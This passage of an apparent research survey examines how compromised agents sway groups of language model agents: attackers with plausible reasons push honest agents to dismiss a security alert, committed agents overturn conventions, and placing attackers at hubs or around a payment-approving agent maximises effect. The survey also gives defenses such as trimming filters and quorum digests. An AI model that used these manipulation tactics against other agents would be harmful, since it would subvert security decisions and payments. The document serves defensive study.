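The errors with two, four and five attackers are all below one percentage point. The test was lenient, since a forecast passed if it came within five points, and guessing 65% every time would also have passed. But that guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the real forecasts. The four forecasts for 24 and 48 agents also passed, although each was two to three points too high.

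The method did much worse on the alert with the missing entry. At the end of a 30-round attack by six agents, the forecast rate was 48%, but the measured rate was 60%. The agents had become more willing to dismiss the alert than expected from their earlier logs, even with the same number of dismissals in memory.

None of the groups suddenly flipped. Even when half of the agents were attackers, the honest agents' dismissal rate rose from about half to about two thirds. Honest agents resisted much better in another test, where a clear written policy required escalation because an audit record was missing. Their dismissal rate stayed at about 1% with six attackers that gave no reasons, and rose to 5% when attackers added an expert-sounding reason.

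### Capture and recovery

Magistrali and Shani count a group as captured when, at the end of three rounds in a row, at least 75% of the honest agents chose to dismiss in their latest decision. With six honest agents, that means at least five.

Groups can meet this definition by chance. If six agents each dismiss 69% of the time, at least five will do so in about 40% of rounds, and three such rounds in a row are likely at some point in a long attack. All eight groups in one set of runs with six attackers among twelve agents were captured within 60 rounds, but one of eight groups with no attackers was also captured in that time.

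The experimenters then ended the attack in three ways, each tested on four captured groups. They replaced the attackers with fresh honest agents, turned them into honest agents that kept their memories, or removed them. All 12 groups left the captured state within nine rounds, and the average dismissal rate ended between 52% and 55%, close to where it had started. A longer attack didn't do more lasting harm. The average rate returned to 53% whether the experimenters replaced the attackers after 5 rounds or after 30.

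Individual groups recovered less consistently. All four groups whose attackers were removed but not replaced were captured again between rounds 48 and 56 of the recovery. The other groups were not captured again, but the experimenters followed them for only 55 or 60 rounds instead of 90. By a rough calculation, only one group in four or five would have been captured again if the six remaining agents had each dismissed independently about 53% of the time. The agents' decisions are therefore probably more correlated than the model assumes. When the experimenters repeated the replacement test with eight groups, only four ended within five points of their own starting rate.

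### Why one kind of group recovers and the other does not

Whether the damage lasts depends on how steep the response curve is. In Magistrali and Shani's model of a group without attackers, a ten-point rise in the dismissal rate shrinks to about 4.7 points at the next step and 2.2 at the one after, so the disturbance dies out. The group has only one stable state, and attackers can move it only while they are present. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a small push from the 60% dividing line nearly doubles at each step. The group moves away from the line toward one of two stable states, and an attack that pushes it across the line has a permanent effect.

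Magistrali and Shani can't be sure that their curve is shallow enough to guarantee a single stable state, which requires that its slope never exceed one. They calculated an upper limit of 0.904 for the slope, but the 95% interval for this limit runs from 0.783 to 1.021. The slope itself seems to be lower, peaking at about 0.61 without attackers and staying below one every time they resampled the data. These results describe the fitted curve, which may not reflect everything the agents do, as the repeated captures suggest.

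The experiments differed in several ways that could affect the slope:

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B only |
| Decision | Which of two opinions to support | Whether to dismiss a described alert |
| What an agent sees | Every other agent's current opinion | Its last five encounters |
| Reward for matching | None | 100 points, or a loss of 50 for differing |
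| Sampling temperature | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The model may explain much of the difference. When De Marzo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question, it also had only one stable state, while Gemma 3 27B had two. They found that smaller models generally conform less. Magistrali and Shani also tested models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but those models gave nearly the same answer to each alert every time. Their answers varied too little to fit a response curve, so it is still unknown whether an attack on them would do lasting damage.

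A short memory doesn't guarantee recovery. Flint and colleagues found that both conventions were stable for many combinations of model and word pair, even though their naming game used the same five-encounter memory and the same points. Their Llama agents used the larger 70B version. Their agents also had no evidence about which word was better, whereas the security agents reread the alert before every decision. The alert may act as a bias that keeps pulling the group back.

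Temperature could matter too. Magistrali and Shani calculated that at a temperature of 0.2, the upper limit on the slope would rise to 1.19, too high to rule out a second stable state. But they didn't run any groups at that setting. De Marzo and colleagues saw little change between 0.1 and 0.5 in the two models they checked. Nobody has run the same model through both experiments, which would show how much each difference contributes.

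### Do agents resist better when they see each other's reasons?

In the experiments above, honest agents never saw one another's reasons, although some of the attackers gave theirs. Magistrali and Shani also tried adding each honest agent's one-sentence reason to its partner's memory. They used the alert with the missing entry. Three of the twelve agents (25%) were attackers, and each attacker gave an expert-sounding reason for dismissing the alert. With the honest agents' reasons hidden, the attack raised the dismissal rate from 26% to 47%. When those reasons were visible, the rate was 43% without the attack and 41% with it.

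With the reasons visible, the attack had no effect, but the reasons had already raised the dismissal rate almost as much as the attack did. A follow-up experiment separated the two effects, using the other backup alert and six attackers (50%). It ran each group both with and without the attack. In one version, random words of the same length replaced the honest agents' reasons.

| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissal rate without attack | With attack | Groups captured |
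|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Real | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Real reasons again made the attack itself less effective, but every group was still captured because the agents had already persuaded one another to dismiss before the attackers arrived. Random words did not weaken the attack, and they prevented most captures only because the agents started out dismissing less often. A developer who counted only captures would have concluded that random words were the best defense.

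Attackers can also give reasons for a wrong answer to make it more persuasive. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a wrong answer from one other agent, either alone or with a plausible but false explanation. Adding the explanation raised the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had looked easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate.

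Sharing reasoning also didn't help much when there were no attackers. When five GPT-4o agents saw one another's full reasoning, their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time. The vote was right just as often when each agent reconsidered its answer alone, which used far less text.

Having agents reason before they answer looks more promising. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when they had to reply at once, and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. De Marzo and colleagues' agents gave only an opinion, and Magistrali and Shani's gave their answer before their reason. Agents that reason first might therefore have a shallower response curve and less risk of lasting damage,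 but nobody has tested this in a group over many rounds.

Soffer and colleagues also found that models replying immediately followed a wrong majority 16.7% of the time when its members were labeled as part of the model's own group, and 7.6% of the time when they were labeled as outsiders. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups had this effect. An attacker that can choose its own label would therefore benefit from using its target's. Most of the difference disappeared when models reasoned before replying.

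## Does it matter who talks to whom?

In most of the protocols and experiments so far, any agent could talk to any other. But many real agents have a fixed set of contacts, such as the suppliers and banks that one firm deals with. An agent's neighbors are the agents it exchanges messages with directly. When agents have few neighbors, whether a given number of compromised agents is harmless or does severe damage can depend on where they are in the network.

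### One bad relay among four agents

Agents that aren't neighbors have to pass messages through others, and a relay can lie. In this network, X and Y can reach each other only through U and W:

```
      U
    /   \
   X     Y
    \   /
      W
```

Suppose X sends Y its vote on a payment through U and W. U reports that X voted to pay, and W reports that X voted to refuse. Either X voted to pay and W is lying, or X voted to refuse and U is lying. X is honest in both cases, so Y should record its true vote, but Y can't tell which vote that is because it receives the same messages in both cases. Asking X again doesn't help, because every answer also passes through U or W.

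These four agents can't tolerate one Byzantine member, although four agents that are all neighbors can. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, uses a similar network to prove a general limit. If U and W each stand for a block of f agents, an attacker who controls either block can deceive Y in the same way. A group therefore needs more than 2f agents between any two members that aren't neighbors. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. Dolev (1982) states in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that agreement is possible if and only if f is less than half the connectivity and less than a third of all agents.

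With a connectivity of 2f + 1, any two agents have at least 2f + 1 paths between them that share no relay. The sender puts one copy of its message on each path. At most f copies pass through a compromised agent, so at least f + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver accepts a value only when f + 1 separate paths deliver it. Each relay also records on each copy which neighbor sent it. If a compromised agent invents many copies, its name therefore appears on all of them, and the receiver counts them as one path. This works even if no agent knows the layout of the network.

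This guarantee requires each agent to have many neighbors. In a group of 100 that must tolerate 33 Byzantine agents, every agent needs at least 67 neighbors. In a group of 10,000 where some agent has only four, the guarantee covers at most one Byzantine agent (0.01%). When message delays are known, signatures reduce the requirement to f + 1 paths, where f is the number of Byzantine agents, because a relay can drop a signed message but can't alter it.

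### A limit on bad neighbors

Tracking routes takes a lot of messages. When agents are trying to agree on a number, a simpler approach is for each one to discard extreme values from its neighbors. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a version that needs no knowledge of the wider network. They can assume that each honest agent has at most b compromised neighbors, instead of limiting the total number of compromised agents. In each round, an agent discards up to b values above its own and up to b below it, then averages the rest with its own.

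High connectivity doesn't guarantee that this works. One of their examples has eight agents in two camps of four. Each agent neighbors the other three in its camp and exactly two in the other camp. Suppose the first camp estimates a price at $100, the second at $110, and b is 2. An agent in the first camp hears $100 three times and $110 twice. It discards both higher values and stays at $100. The second camp stays at $110 for the same reason, so the two never agree, even though all eight are honest. The network's connectivity is five, so the same group could tolerate two Byzantine members (25%) if it relayed messages along separate paths.

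The filter needs the network to have a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two camps with no members in common, at least one camp contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that camp. The two camps don't have to include every agent. In the network of eight, every agent has exactly two neighbors in the other camp, so the network is not 3-robust.

Five agents that are all neighbors pass the test for r = 3. The smaller of any two camps has at most two members, so each member has at most one neighbor inside its camp and at least three of its four neighbors outside.

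LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest agents converge on a value within the range of their starting values if the network is (2b + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate camps of agents, some agent in one of them hears from at least 2b + 1 agents outside its camp. Up to b of those outsiders may be lying and the filter may discard b honest values, but at least one honest outside value remains and pulls the agent toward the others. Slightly less robustness may not be enough, since *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) gives examples of 2b-robust networks that fail.

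Testing a large network directly is impractical because there are too many pairs of camps to check. Ten agents can form 28,501 pairs, and fifty can form more than 10²³. But building a network that is certain to pass is easy, because an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent links to at least r existing members.

For example, the five agents above can be extended to a network of 10,000 by adding agents in a line, each linked to the three before it. This network is 3-robust, so it tolerates one compromised neighbor per honest agent. If every seventh agent is compromised, no honest agent has two compromised neighbors, and the guarantee holds against 1,428 compromised agents (14%). Yet two compromised agents (0.02%) can defeat it if they are next to each other in the line. When both report a price of $0, a neighbor they share filters out one zero but keeps the other, which pulls its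 estimate below every price an honest agent reported.

If all 10,000 agents were linked to one another, the network could tolerate 3,333 Byzantine agents in any position, but it would need almost 50 million links, compared with about 30,000 for the line. The line is also slower because information travels at most three places per round, so an estimate at one end takes more than 3,300 rounds to affect the other.

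### The exact condition for local trimming

(2b + 1)-robustness is sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) gives the exact condition when at most f agents in total are Byzantine. For any two disjoint groups of agents that remain after removing any set of up to f agents, at least one group must have a member that hears from at least f + 1 of the remaining agents outside its group.

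If the condition fails, the agents that were set aside can keep the two camps from ever agreeing. They send low values to the low camp and high values to the high camp. Each member hears from at most f honest outsiders, so it can't rule out that those outsiders are the compromised ones, and the safe choice is to keep its current value. This defeats any method in which agents must stay within the honest range and calculate their next value only from their current one and the latest messages.

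A cube-shaped network, with an agent at each corner and a link along each edge, shows how much stricter this condition is than Dolev's. Its connectivity is three, which is enough to survive one Byzantine agent by relaying. But each agent on the top face has only one neighbor on the bottom face, and local trimming requires two, so it can't survive even one Byzantine agent.

Vaidya and colleagues also describe a network that always works, with a core of 2f + 1 agents that are all linked to one another and to every agent outside the core. With 100 agents and f = 1, this requires 294 of the 4,950 possible links. With f = 33, it requires 4,422, or 89% of them. The guarantee holds even if the attacker compromises f of these hubs, because every agent hears from enough of the others.

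A compromised hub can still steer the result. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1, and compromised the hub, the best-connected agent. Without a filter, the hub pulled the honest agents outside that range. With a filter, the honest agents agreed on a value inside the range, but the hub could choose that value by repeating it.

### What hubs do to the critical fraction

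Conventions spread through agents that imitate their neighbors without a filter. Passaro and colleagues used their lookup tables for four language models to test how network structure changes the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. They compared a well-mixed population with three networks in which each agent's neighbors are fixed. In the uneven network, most agents have four to nine neighbors, but a few hubs have up to 100. In the nearly even network, agents have 4.8 neighbors on average, and large hubs are rare. In the third network, every agent has exactly four neighbors.

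Passaro and colleagues used populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents to study how conventions form, and 10,000 agents to test attacks. To locate a critical fraction, they tried fewer committed agents if an attack succeeded in at least half of its runs, and more if it didn't. They kept halving the remaining range until it was no wider than 100 agents, or one percentage point of the population.

The table gives the median across all models, word pairs and directions of attack.

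| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most neighbors | 260 of 10,000 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random agents | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Agents with the fewest neighbors | 3,490 (34.9%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

Hubs are effective because they take part in more conversations. These simulations repeatedly picked a random link and had the two agents it connected play, so an agent with 55 neighbors played about 14 times as often as one with four.

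This seems to account for nearly all of the difference between positions. The published figures imply that on the uneven network, the 260 hubs, the 1,600 random agents and the 3,490 agents with the fewest neighbors each hold, as a group, about 16% of all link ends (every link has two). In all three cases, an honest agent would meet a committed one in about one game in six. On the nearly even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for each position. These are rough figures based on medians, so they may not hold for every model and word. But they suggest that a defender should measure what share of conversations an attacker could take part in, as well as how many agents it controls.

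For some conventions, the attackers' position in the network hardly matters. Three of QwQ's conventions held until at least 97% of all agents were committed, even when the attackers took the best-connected places first. At the other extreme, between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 overturned six of Llama's weak conventions, too few for their position to make a measurable difference.

### When fixed neighbors help the attacker

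The next table compares the networks with attackers in random positions. As before, the strong word is the one that a well-mixed population prefers.

| Model and convention under attack | Four neighbors each | Nearly even | Uneven | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
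| Phi-4, weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B, strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Having fewer neighbors made GPT-4o's and Phi-4's conventions easier to overturn, along with QwQ's weak ones. A developer who tested Phi-4 in a well-mixed population would expect its strong conventions to withstand 2,800 attackers, but about 1,280 are enough to overturn them if each agent has four neighbors. Llama's strong conventions became harder to overturn with fewer neighbors, while QwQ's strong conventions showed no consistent pattern. The network made no significant difference to Llama's weak conventions.

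The number of neighbors matters only when agents keep meeting the same ones. According to Passaro and colleagues' equations, a population with four neighbors each would behave like a well-mixed one if the software reshuffled everyone's neighbors before each game. When 12.8% of agents are committed, about 8% of the honest agents have at least two committed agents among their four neighbors, so they hear the new word in at least half of their games. They may switch early and then help convert others. This is a plausible explanation for most of the models, but it doesn't explain Llama, and the experimenters reshuffled neighbors only in populations without attackers.

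Fixed neighbors can also make a group abandon a convention that nobody is attacking. Llama agents kept "her" in a well-mixed population but switched to "his" on all three networks. In other cases, fixed neighbors help a group agree. Well-mixed Llama populations of 1,000 or more never settled on "young" or "old", whereas 10,000 agents with four neighbors each typically did so within 77 rounds. With reshuffled neighbors, the agents again failed to agree.

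The network can change which word the agents agree on. Well-mixed populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he", but with four neighbors each they chose "he" in 95% of runs. Most models also took longer to agree when each agent had few neighbors, up to 12 times as long as in a well-mixed population for one of QwQ's word pairs. With 16 neighbors, none of QwQ's pairs took more than 1.8 times as long.

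### Small groups that split without an attack

A network can prevent agreement by letting separate parts settle on different conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran naming games in which 16 agents chose from ten letters, with no attackers. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had three neighbors. Four of the eight networks mixed agents widely, and the other four mostly divided them into clusters with few links between them. They call the second type centralized, although all its agents have the same number of neighbors.

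They also varied how many games each agent remembered. In the table, a group has settled when its number of competing letters stays close to its final level, which may be more than one letter.

| Network | Games remembered | Games until the group settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely mixed | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Widely mixed | 5 | 482 | 91.5% |
| Widely mixed | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
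| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 5 | 284 | 90.6% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory made widely mixed groups settle more slowly but clustered groups settle faster. The clustered groups settled into a division, because each cluster quickly adopted its own letter and then had little reason to change. Longer memory left more competing letters in both types of network, and clustered networks kept more of them overall. In the models of human conventions, longer memory made a group's convention harder to overturn, and here it also made agreement harder to reach.

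A high match rate can hide such a division. Agents in a cluster talk mostly to one another, so about nine in ten games can end in a match while the group as a whole uses several letters. Agents that link two clusters match less often because their neighbors disagree, so a monitoring system that treated frequent mismatches as a sign of compromise would tend to flag these honest agents.

The experiment can't show whether clusters would contain an attack or help it become established. It also used only one model, Gemini. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of 240 sampled decisions, but nobody ran whole groups on them.

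### The weakest position and the average one

In both the proofs and the simulations, the number of compromised agents a network can tolerate depends on where they are, but the two give very different numbers for the same network. When 10,000 agents have four neighbors each, Dolev's theorem guarantees exact agreement against at most one Byzantine agent. In the simulations, overturning one of GPT-4o's strong conventions typically took 1,220 randomly placed agents.

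The guarantee covers attackers in the worst positions, whatever they do, and it fails if even one honest agent decides differently from the others. The simulated attackers only repeated a word, and they had to convert the population to succeed. The figure of 1,220 is the median of the thresholds for different word pairs, and at each threshold about half of the runs succeed, so a smaller attack may succeed through luck or a different choice of word.

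The two kinds of failure also put different agents at risk. An attacker that wants to change everyone's convention gains most from compromising hubs, because they take part in many conversations. A single agent is easiest to deceive if it has few neighbors. On the uneven network, changing a typical convention takes about 260 compromised hubs, but four compromised agents can control everything that an agent with four neighbors hears. If that agent approves payments, the attacker may not need to convert any other agents.

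## Which classical guarantees carry over to language model agents?

The proofs about networks, like those for groups in which every agent can reach every other, assume that honest agents follow an exact procedure. A language model agent often gets only a description of the goal and has to work out what to send and when to stop. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) finds that groups of such agents share the basic structure of a computer network, but notes that they communicate in natural language, which can be ambiguous, and that their failures can involve errors of meaning and depend on chance.

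The classical bounds hold for any starting votes, so they apply in full when a model chooses only its agent's first vote and ordinary code does the rest. In the payment example, the model can read the invoice and choose "pay" or "refuse", and the code can then sign the vote, relay the other agents' votes and count them. The bounds no longer apply if the model itself decides in every round what to send and whether the group has finished.

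### Agreement without attackers

In a March 2026 paper, Berdoz and colleagues left these decisions to the model. They asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

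Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without attackers succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most of the failures were timeouts.

Mentioning traitors also seemed to hurt. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, and in 75.4% when it didn't, although all the agents were honest in both cases. Suspicion may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt without the warning also stated that every agent was honest and told the agents to trust one another. The prompt with the warning also contradicted itself. One line required all agents to propose the same number to win, which a single traitor could prevent, while another required this only of the honest agents.

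Larger models have had trouble with related tasks. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a data set among 2 to 100 agents, which had to compute something from the whole, such as its largest number. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of three open models, with an average success rate of 36.9%, including 62% on the simplest tasks and 12% on the hardest. The tasks themselves were not the main obstacle, since even groups of two GPT-OSS-120B agents lost 15% to 49% of the success rate that a single agent achieved with all the data. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

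### A fixed rule would agree in one round

Berdoz and colleagues' task is easy for ordinary code. Their attackers can't send different messages to different agents, forge messages or block them, so after one exchange every honest agent has the same list of numbers, and those that apply the same rule to it get the same result. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes the classical version of this step, in which agents use a broadcast protocol to get identical lists and then output the most frequent value.

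The median works well for numbers. Suppose eight honest agents propose 4, 9, 15, 22, 28, 33, 41 and 47, four attackers join them, and the rule is to take the sixth-lowest of the twelve numbers. Every honest agent gets 33 if the attackers all send 50, and 9 if they all send 0. The attackers can't push the result outside the range of the honest proposals, because four numbers are too few to fill either the lowest six places or the highest seven.

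Berdoz and colleagues define success more strictly: an honest agent must have started with the chosen number. If all four attackers send 30, the sixth-lowest number is 30, which no honest agent proposed. No other rule can guarantee an honest agent's number here either, because under the limit for open-ended answers, a group choosing among 51 numbers needs at least 52 agents to guarantee this with one attacker, and 205 with four.

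A lottery can still give the group decent odds. If a shared random draw picked one of the twelve senders after everyone had sent a number, the winner would be honest two times in three. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (Goren, Moses and Spiegelman, 2020) works out the best possible odds when messages may take any amount of time. With three agents compromised, a group of ten designed to survive that many can guarantee a 57% chance (4/7) of choosing a value that some agent was really given at the start, instead of one the attackers made up. With one compromised, the chance is 86% (6/7). No protocol can guarantee better odds unless nearly all the agents start with the same value.

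Without attackers, every number on the list comes from an honest agent, so the rule "take the lowest", which can be written in one line of code, would have met the strict definition in all 600 runs. The agents failed to meet it 58.4% of the time.

The middle value in a list can be a good answer or a meaningless one, depending on what the numbers represent. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agents measuring a room's temperature. Their readings differ slightly, and any value within the honest range will do. But if the numbers stand for candidates in an election, or for suppliers numbered 1 to 5, a value between two of them means nothing.

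When attackers can equivocate, the honest agents' lists may differ and one round is no longer enough. *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity* (Stolz and Wattenhofer, 2015) presents a protocol for this case that keeps the decision close to the honest agents' median. The protocol takes f + 1 phases and needs at least 3f + 1 agents.

A fixed rule guarantees that agents agree, but letting a language model decide may lead to a better choice. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested agents that wanted the same goal and had to settle who would get it without discussion. Letting the models decide shortened the average finishing time for all seven models, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps compared with a fixed rule based on numbering. The best possible assignment took about 13 steps. How often the agents agreed depended strongly on the model, and some models agreed often but chose badly.

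### Why the attackers caused deadlock

Berdoz and colleagues also added one to four attackers to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely ended on a wrong number, and most failed runs timed out.

The stopping rule accounts for part of this. Attackers count toward the total number of agents, so each one that refuses to vote for stopping leaves more for the honest agents to do:

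| Attackers | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes needed if attackers withhold theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (11%) | 9 | 6 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 (20%) | 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 (27%) | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 (33%) | 12 | 8 | 8 of 8 |

With three or four attackers, one honest agent that keeps voting to continue can block the group until time runs out. An agent might do this if it took literally the line in its prompt about all agents proposing the same number. The voting rule can't explain every failure, though, because with one attacker the group could finish even if two honest agents kept voting to continue.

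The four attackers could also have all voted to stop. They would then have needed only four honest votes to end the run, perhaps while the honest agents still held different numbers. But their prompt advised them to vote to stop only after the honest agents had agreed. Wrong outcomes were therefore rare partly because of the attackers' instructions, so their rarity is weak evidence that the honest agents resist manipulation.

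Classical protocols for known message delays can avoid both problems by running for a fixed number of rounds, so no agent has to judge whether the group has finished.

### A trimming filter in front of the model

Anand and Pappas dropped the vote in their experiments, published in June 2026. Fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, exchanged whole numbers from 0 to 50 for a fixed number of rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended on the same number, whoever had proposed it. Each agent saw only the numbers from the previous round and was prompted to move toward the bulk of them. Some attackers pushed toward 0 and others toward 50, to drive the honest agents' numbers apart.

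With 15 honest agents, the one-third bound allows up to seven attackers (32% of 22 agents). The unaided agents often failed with far fewer attackers. Anand and Pappas then used code to apply a trimming filter to each list of numbers before it was passed to the model. The table gives the share of successful runs at three sampling temperatures, with ten runs per figure.

| Temperature | Filter | No attackers | 2 attackers (12%) | 4 attackers (21%) |
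|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | – | 100% | 90% |

In the main experiment, with 30 runs for each number of attackers, groups with the filter agreed almost every time, even with more than seven attackers. Without the filter, groups with six attackers (29%) failed in all 30 runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

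A defender rarely knows f exactly, so Anand and Pappas also tried a filter that assumed six attackers when there were zero, two or four. All 30 runs succeeded, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without the filter, respectively. The filter helps even without attackers because it leaves only a few numbers from the middle of the list, so all the models receive nearly the same numbers. They did not test underestimates, which are more dangerous because they let some of the attackers' numbers through.

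They also tested a network in which agents hear from only some of the others. They checked every way of dividing up the agents and confirmed that the network meets Vaidya and colleagues' condition for local trimming with up to four attackers but not with five. Unaided agents usually reached agreement despite up to four attackers and did worse with more, and the filter helped little. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's many links already gave the honest majority enough weight. That can't be the whole explanation, since unaided agents did worse when every agent was linked to all the others.

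The individual percentages are rough. At a temperature of 0.5 with two attackers and no filter, the success rates in different ten-run tests ranged from 10% to 70%. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The percentages also apply only to attackers that push toward extremes, not to subtler ones.

### What the filter leaves to the model

With at most f attackers, the filter keeps the numbers given to the model within the honest range, but the model's reply can still fall outside it. If code rejected any reply outside the filtered range, no attacker could move the group beyond what honest agents had proposed.

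That still wouldn't ensure agreement. Suppose two honest agents both see numbers from 20 to 30, and one always picks the lowest while the other always picks the highest. Both stay within the permitted range, but they never agree. The classical proof of convergence requires every agent to average in a prescribed way. If code also does the averaging, the proof applies in full, but the model supplies only the first estimate.

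Anand and Pappas prove only approximate agreement. They treat agreement to within less than one as exact because two different whole numbers are at least one apart, but averages are rarely whole numbers. Two agents at 24.4 and 24.6, for example, round to 24 and 25. The groups in the experiment did reach exact agreement.

Text answers can't be ranked from highest to lowest, so agents can't filter them by discarding the extremes. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, each agent instead filters the answers it receives by rating its own confidence in them. This prevents a sender from promoting its answer by claiming to be certain, which was possible in an earlier design that relied on self-reported confidence. But the filter depends on how well the receiving agent's model judges the answers.

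### A majority that may change its mind

In a classical protocol, code records what an agent has supported and prevents it from later supporting something else. Agents that discuss an answer have no such record to bind them, so any of them may reconsider after the next message.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three agents working on a math question. In one round, they answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A program that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

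Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers after seeing another model's. On 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 answers after seeing those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one after seeing Llama's.

In Aegean, a protocol by Ruan and colleagues, an elected leader collects answers and reasoning from a majority of the agents, sends the collection to everyone and asks for revised answers. The protocol returns an answer once enough agents have supported it for a set number of rounds in a row. In a test with three agents on grade-school math problems, where two agents had to agree, accuracy was 85% when one round of agreement was enough and about 98% when two were required. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and didn't improve accuracy.

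An answer that has lasted two rounds could still change in the next one, so Aegean's proof guarantees only that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. This guarantee depends on the assumption that an agent shown several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them.

Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption, and their data support it only in part. On the MMLU questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1's went from 62% to 63%. If DeepSeek-R1 had ended up right whenever either model was right at first, then at least one of them was right at first on at most 63% of the questions. Llama would then have had to reach correct answers that neither model had given before on at least another 16%. More likely, DeepSeek-R1 ignored some correct answers.

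An attacker can also break the assumption by giving a plausible but false explanation for a wrong answer, as in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Aegean isn't designed for such attacks, and its proofs cover only agents that stop responding, provided a majority keeps working. Only the leader returns the group's answer, so a compromised leader could return anything.

Agents can also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave each agent the answer that a real person had held before a group discussion, then let the agents discuss the task. The agent groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups, only 24% of which had done so. This is compatible with the timeouts in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, because the agents there had no argument for any particular number, whereas a reasoning task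 has an answer they can defend.

Code can commit each agent to an answer after a discussion by recording the agent's final answer and sending only that one. The classical guarantees then apply to the recorded answers. But validity protects whatever the honest agents believe at that point, even if the attackers talked them into it.

### When two answers count as the same

A protocol that waits for seven matching replies needs a way to tell whether replies match. This is easy for numbers but harder for sentences. Depending on the task, Aegean checks whether the answers are identical, measures how similar their wording is, or uses a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing.

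An ambiguous answer can let two conflicting decisions both reach a quorum, even if no honest agent lies. The classical quorum argument relies on honest agents never supporting both sides. Suppose three of the ten payment agents are compromised, the quorum is seven, and one honest agent writes "pay half now and the rest on delivery". One agent's program counts this as approval and another's counts it as refusal. If three of the other honest agents want to pay, three want to refuse, and the compromised agents tell each side that they support it, both sides reach seven.

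*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore assumes that a fixed procedure assigns equivalent answers to the same category, and says that developers must justify this assumption for each application. In the paper's basic design, one participant proposes an action, and the others endorse it, reject it or abstain instead of writing their own answers. Each vote includes a digest, a short code calculated from the proposal's text, so that nobody can count votes on two different versions together. This design makes matching exact, but the proposer controls what the group considers.

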